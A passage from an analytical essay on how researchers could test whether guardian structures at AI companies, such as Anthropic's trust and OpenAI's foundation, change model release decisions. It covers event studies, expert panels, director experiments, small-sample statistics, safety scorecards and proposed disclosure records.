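Outside AI, researchers have used changes in the law for this kind of comparison. The Cato Institute's *What Are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?* summarises a study by Benjamin Bennett and colleagues of a US legal change that weakened directors' duties to shareholders. They found that directors did not necessarily give more weight to other groups or to the company's long-term interests. This finding is consistent with the weakness of public benefit corporation (PBC) law, but it is weaker evidence about a trust or foundation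 that can replace the directors.

### What share prices can and cannot measure

An event study of a piece of news starts with several months of prices, from which the researcher works out how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return on day t is the part of the movement that this pattern does not explain:

AR(t) = R(t) − [a + b × M(t)]

R(t) is the share's return that day, M(t) is the market's return, and a and b describe the normal pattern. If news takes several days to spread, the researcher adds up the abnormal returns over those days.

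Suppose Anthropic announces that its trustees have gained a veto over releases. The market falls 1% that day and Anthropic's shares fall 4%. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, the researcher would expect a fall of 1.5%, so the abnormal return is −2.5%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of $37.5 billion.

However, a young technology company's shares often move sharply for no clear reason. If unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 4%, a change would have to be about 8% to stand out. That is $120 billion, far more than most governance changes are likely to cost. Anthropic's shares have also traded only since 19 November 2026, too short a time to estimate a and b well. The method also works only when the news is a surprise, because the share price already reflects what investors expect.

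Even a perfect event study would measure only the effect on investors, so it couldn't show whether society gains. If the trustees' veto costs investors $10 billion and spares hospitals $40 billion of expected damage, the study records a loss of $10 billion. Meta's share price has the same limit as the directors' duties in Laster's ruling, because it reflects harm to other companies only where that harm comes back to Meta through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

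A researcher could widen the study by adding up abnormal returns across the whole stock market, including software firms and listed hospital chains that might suffer an attack. This would capture some of the externality but leave out the effects on public hospitals and private individuals, and whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay.

### Expert review and recorded forecasts

Expert reviewers can consider benefits and harms that share prices don't reflect. Researchers would collect the evidence that managers had on the day of each past release, remove the company's name, any details of its governance and anything that happened later, and ask experts whether they would release, restrict or delay the system. If companies with guardians matched the experts' choices more often, that would suggest that they make better decisions.

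Researchers would have to hide the outcome from the reviewers, because people who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was predictable. Hiding the company would be harder, since any AI expert would recognise the file on Mythos and many would remember what followed. The file would also contain only the tests that managers chose to run. Experts may lean towards caution because nobody will blame them for benefits that the public never received. Researchers should therefore ask them to estimate what the public would lose by waiting, as well as the danger of release.

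A panel of experts can make fewer mistakes than a single expert. If five experts each have a 70% chance of choosing correctly and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. Voting helps much less when the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of how far experts agree in general. It reports a survey of 51 experts on 50 practices, in which an average of 85% agreed with each. Agreement was 98% for assessing risks before deployment, but agreeing that a company should assess its model is much easier than agreeing that the results are good enough. The choice of panel would also matter, since respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly on average (1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2) than academics did (1.16).

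If forecasters record their predictions before the release, hindsight can't influence them. They could estimate the chance of serious harm if the company launches now, the chance if it waits four months, and the chance that it would wait even without its committee. OpenAI asked forecasters how GPT-4's launch would affect the race between companies, so the method is practical.

The two estimates of harm are hard to check because the company either launches or waits, so only one of them can be compared with what happens. Small differences in risk are also hard to detect when disasters are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting from outcomes alone that waiting cut the chance of disaster from 3.6% to 2%, a researcher would need about 1,700 delayed releases and 1,700 immediate ones. Forecasters should therefore also predict more common events, such as how many attacks investigators will trace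 to the model in six months, or when a rival will match it. Their accuracy on those questions would give some idea of how far to trust their forecasts of rare disasters.

### Experiments with directors

Directors differ in their attitudes before any law applies to them. *Shareholderism Around the World*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a survey of 1,100 directors from 55 countries that examined how values, culture and legal environments shape their views of shareholders and other groups. Countries with different laws also have different cultures, so such a survey cannot easily isolate the effect of a legal duty. An experiment can isolate it by giving directors the same case and assigning the duty at random.

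No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of governance on an AI release, but Rose's *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (2007) came fairly close. Rose recruited 34 directors of Fortune 200 companies, who had sat on six boards on average, at a training seminar. Half of them, chosen at random, were told to imagine they were directors of a listed corporation, and the other half that they were partners in a private firm. In the first scenario, the business owned some of the last old-growth forest in Oregon. A temporary gap in federal rules let it sell the trees, and its advisers expected higher profits even after accounting for bad publicity. The second scenario added a threat to human health.

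Unlike people in the role of partner, people in the role of director consistently chose shareholder value over social responsibility, even when doing so conflicted with their own ethics. The directors saw the ethical problem but believed the law required them to put shareholders first.

Rose's conclusion that changing the law would do more than teaching ethics is plausible, but the directors may have misunderstood the law, since the business judgment rule would probably have protected a decision to keep the forest. If so, PBC status might change decisions mainly by correcting what directors believe they are allowed to do. The experiment also changed more than the legal duty, because partners give up their own money and directors give up other people's. With 17 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of around 50 percentage points or more in how people voted.

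*An Experimental Test of Fairness Under Agency and Profit Constraints* helps separate the effect of a duty from the effect of acting for someone else. First-year law students played versions of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players became less fair when they acted for someone else with an explicit duty to maximise that person's return, but not when they did so without that duty. This suggests that the wording of a duty can affect behaviour even when nobody enforces it, at least among law students.

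In *Accountability with a Capital “Ism”* (2021), Tomlinson, Silberman and colleagues compared Delaware law with the Accountable Capitalism Act, a bill that would make directors consider everyone a company affects and let employees choose 40% of the board. They recruited 300 people online to play directors in a business simulation, each making 12 decisions. When players had to favour a single group, those chosen by shareholders favoured shareholders about equally often under both laws, and 61% of the time under Delaware law.

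The law made a difference when players could choose a balanced option. Under Delaware law, players still chose the shareholder-only option 43% of the time, significantly more often than under the bill. If real directors behave similarly, a duty to balance interests will have little effect on a yes-or-no vote about a launch and more effect when managers also offer a restricted release. Tomlinson and colleagues also combined players into 3,000 simulated boards, and those with employee directors produced the most balanced results. The researchers caution that the players were online workers rather than executives.

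In an AI version of the experiment, researchers could give every director the same test results and ask whether to release the system, restrict it or delay it for three months. They would assign some directors an ordinary Delaware duty, some a PBC duty and some OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. They could also vary who can remove the director. If 50% of one group and 30% of another voted to release at once, researchers would need about 90 directors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would measure the effect of the duty much better than the effect of pressure from investors and colleagues, because the directors would know that no real investor was about to lose money and no colleague was about to quit.

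### Too few companies

Suppose a researcher scores the releases of seven AI companies and the two with guardians score highest. A permutation test calculates how often that would happen if the label "has guardians" were unrelated to the scores. There are 21 ways to assign two labels to seven companies, and only one gives them to the top two, so the one-sided p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, the lowest the test can give with two such companies out of seven. If the two companies came first and third, a test based on their ranks would give 2/21, or about 0.095, which most researchers would not call significant.

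Scoring more releases from the same seven companies makes each score more precise, but it doesn't lower the smallest possible p-value, because governance varies between companies, not between releases. Adding companies helps a little. Qi cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 12 developers that had trained very large models by mid-2025. With two guardian companies among 12, the smallest possible p-value is 1/66, or 0.015, but some of those developers have little in common with OpenAI. Trying several measures also raises the risk of a false positive. With seven companies and five independent measures, there is a 22% chance that at least one measure puts the two guardian companies on top by luck.

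Selection could bias the comparison, because founders decide whether to appoint guardians, and those who do probably care more about safety in the first place. Cautious founders may likewise be more likely to leave a Danish company to a foundation. The permutation test cannot separate the effect of the trust from that of the people who created it, because any other trait that only those two companies share would give exactly the same p-value.

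Government action can affect releases at several companies at once. The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 ended on 30 June 2026, and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*). OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). A data set that recorded only who had access would count two restricted releases by companies with guardians, even though the government prompted both.

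Comparing companies also assumes that one company's governance does not affect the others. Qi reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's new model beat ChatGPT on major tests, and moved resources to speed up OpenAI's response. Restraint can spread too, since Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to defenders first, months after Anthropic had done the same with Mythos.

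In the worked example from Qi's game, one company's credible commitment to waiting delays the first release to the public by about 20 months, from 0.72 years to 2.40. The company that commits releases at 2.64 years, about three months after its rival, so a researcher who compared the two would credit governance with a delay of only three months.

### What scorecards measure

Several organisations already grade AI companies on safety. The broadest effort is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each graded the areas they knew and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades but didn't publish the individual ones, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts behind a C agreed or differed widely.

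In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed only written policies. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, such as whether a company defines the greatest risk it will accept and who can challenge a decision. They marked down vague promises such as "may consider". The median company scored 18% overall. A company that adopted the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54%.

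| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall (out of 4.3) | Future of Life Institute, governance | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 16% | 16% |

The two companies with guardians come first in every column. If governance grades were assigned at random among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, these two would take the top two grades 1 time in 36. But the result is partly circular, because legal structure is one of the four governance indicators, so a company gets credit for having a guardian whether or not the guardian has ever changed a release. In the evidence it gathered for the previous edition, the institute described Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation at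 length and listed Google simply as a for-profit company.

The other three governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for example, but Meta was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

Written frameworks have the same weakness. xAI released Grok 4 without sharing the test results it had promised in its framework. According to SaferAI's researchers, an early draft of the framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, Grok 4 exceeded those on cyberattacks, and the final version left the limits out. Anthropic earned its top score for a version of its policy that still contained the promise to pause. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened promises to pause, so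 companies with and without guardians did not differ on that point.

A company can also follow a thorough process and still decide badly. SaferAI's researchers point out that they checked whether commitments exist, not whether the commitments are good. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. Many of SaferAI's criteria include practices that Schuett and colleagues found experts broadly support, but that support is not evidence that the practices work.

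Events in summer 2026 provide a rough check on the grades. The institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and Meta a D+. By September all four had disclosed break-ins during tests, so a C+ did not predict that a company would avoid this failure.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) comes closer to measuring results because it tests the models themselves. Its index combines four public tests with one of its own and measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so it penalises excessive caution as well as carelessness, at least in individual answers. A researcher could use the scores to compare a company's models before and after a governance change. The scores would not show whether the company should have released a model a month earlier or to fewer people, and neither of the other scorecards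 measures what the public loses when a useful model's release is delayed.

### The records companies would have to disclose

Nearly every design above fails because the same few documents are unavailable. Companies probably have most of them already, and the minimum set would be small.

| Record | What researchers could learn |
|---|---|
| Managers' launch plan before any outside review, with the date they considered the model ready | How far the final release differed from the plan |
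| The evidence each reviewer received, when it arrived and who prepared it | Whether guardians could have known about the danger |
| Every request for a delay, restriction or further test, with the reason, the response and any dissenting votes | Whether guardians, managers, rivals or a government changed the decision |
| Forecasts of benefits, harms and rivals' release dates, made before the decision | Whether the choice was reasonable at the time |
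| Serious incidents and repairs after release, by date, with how hard the company searched | Whether waiting protected anyone |
| Staff time, computing and estimated sales lost through the review | What the arrangement cost |
| Dated changes to charters, committees and safety frameworks | When to begin a before-and-after comparison |

The company should also list the models it reviewed but never released, because otherwise a committee that stopped the company's most dangerous model would appear to have done nothing.

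Some of these records would help attackers or competitors if they were published immediately. A company could give them to an independent auditor on the day of the decision and publish them a year later, with technical details of dangerous abilities removed. The records need to be deposited that day because managers who write the explanation afterwards can make any delay in releasing a system sound principled. The auditor could also confirm that the company left nothing out of the published version merely because it was embarrassing.

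OpenAI and California could add such a deposit to their existing agreement, and Anthropic could promise one in its public benefit report. Researchers would still need the same records from companies without guardians. Google, Meta and xAI have little reason to volunteer these records, so a legislature would probably have to require every large developer to provide them, as California already does with safety frameworks.
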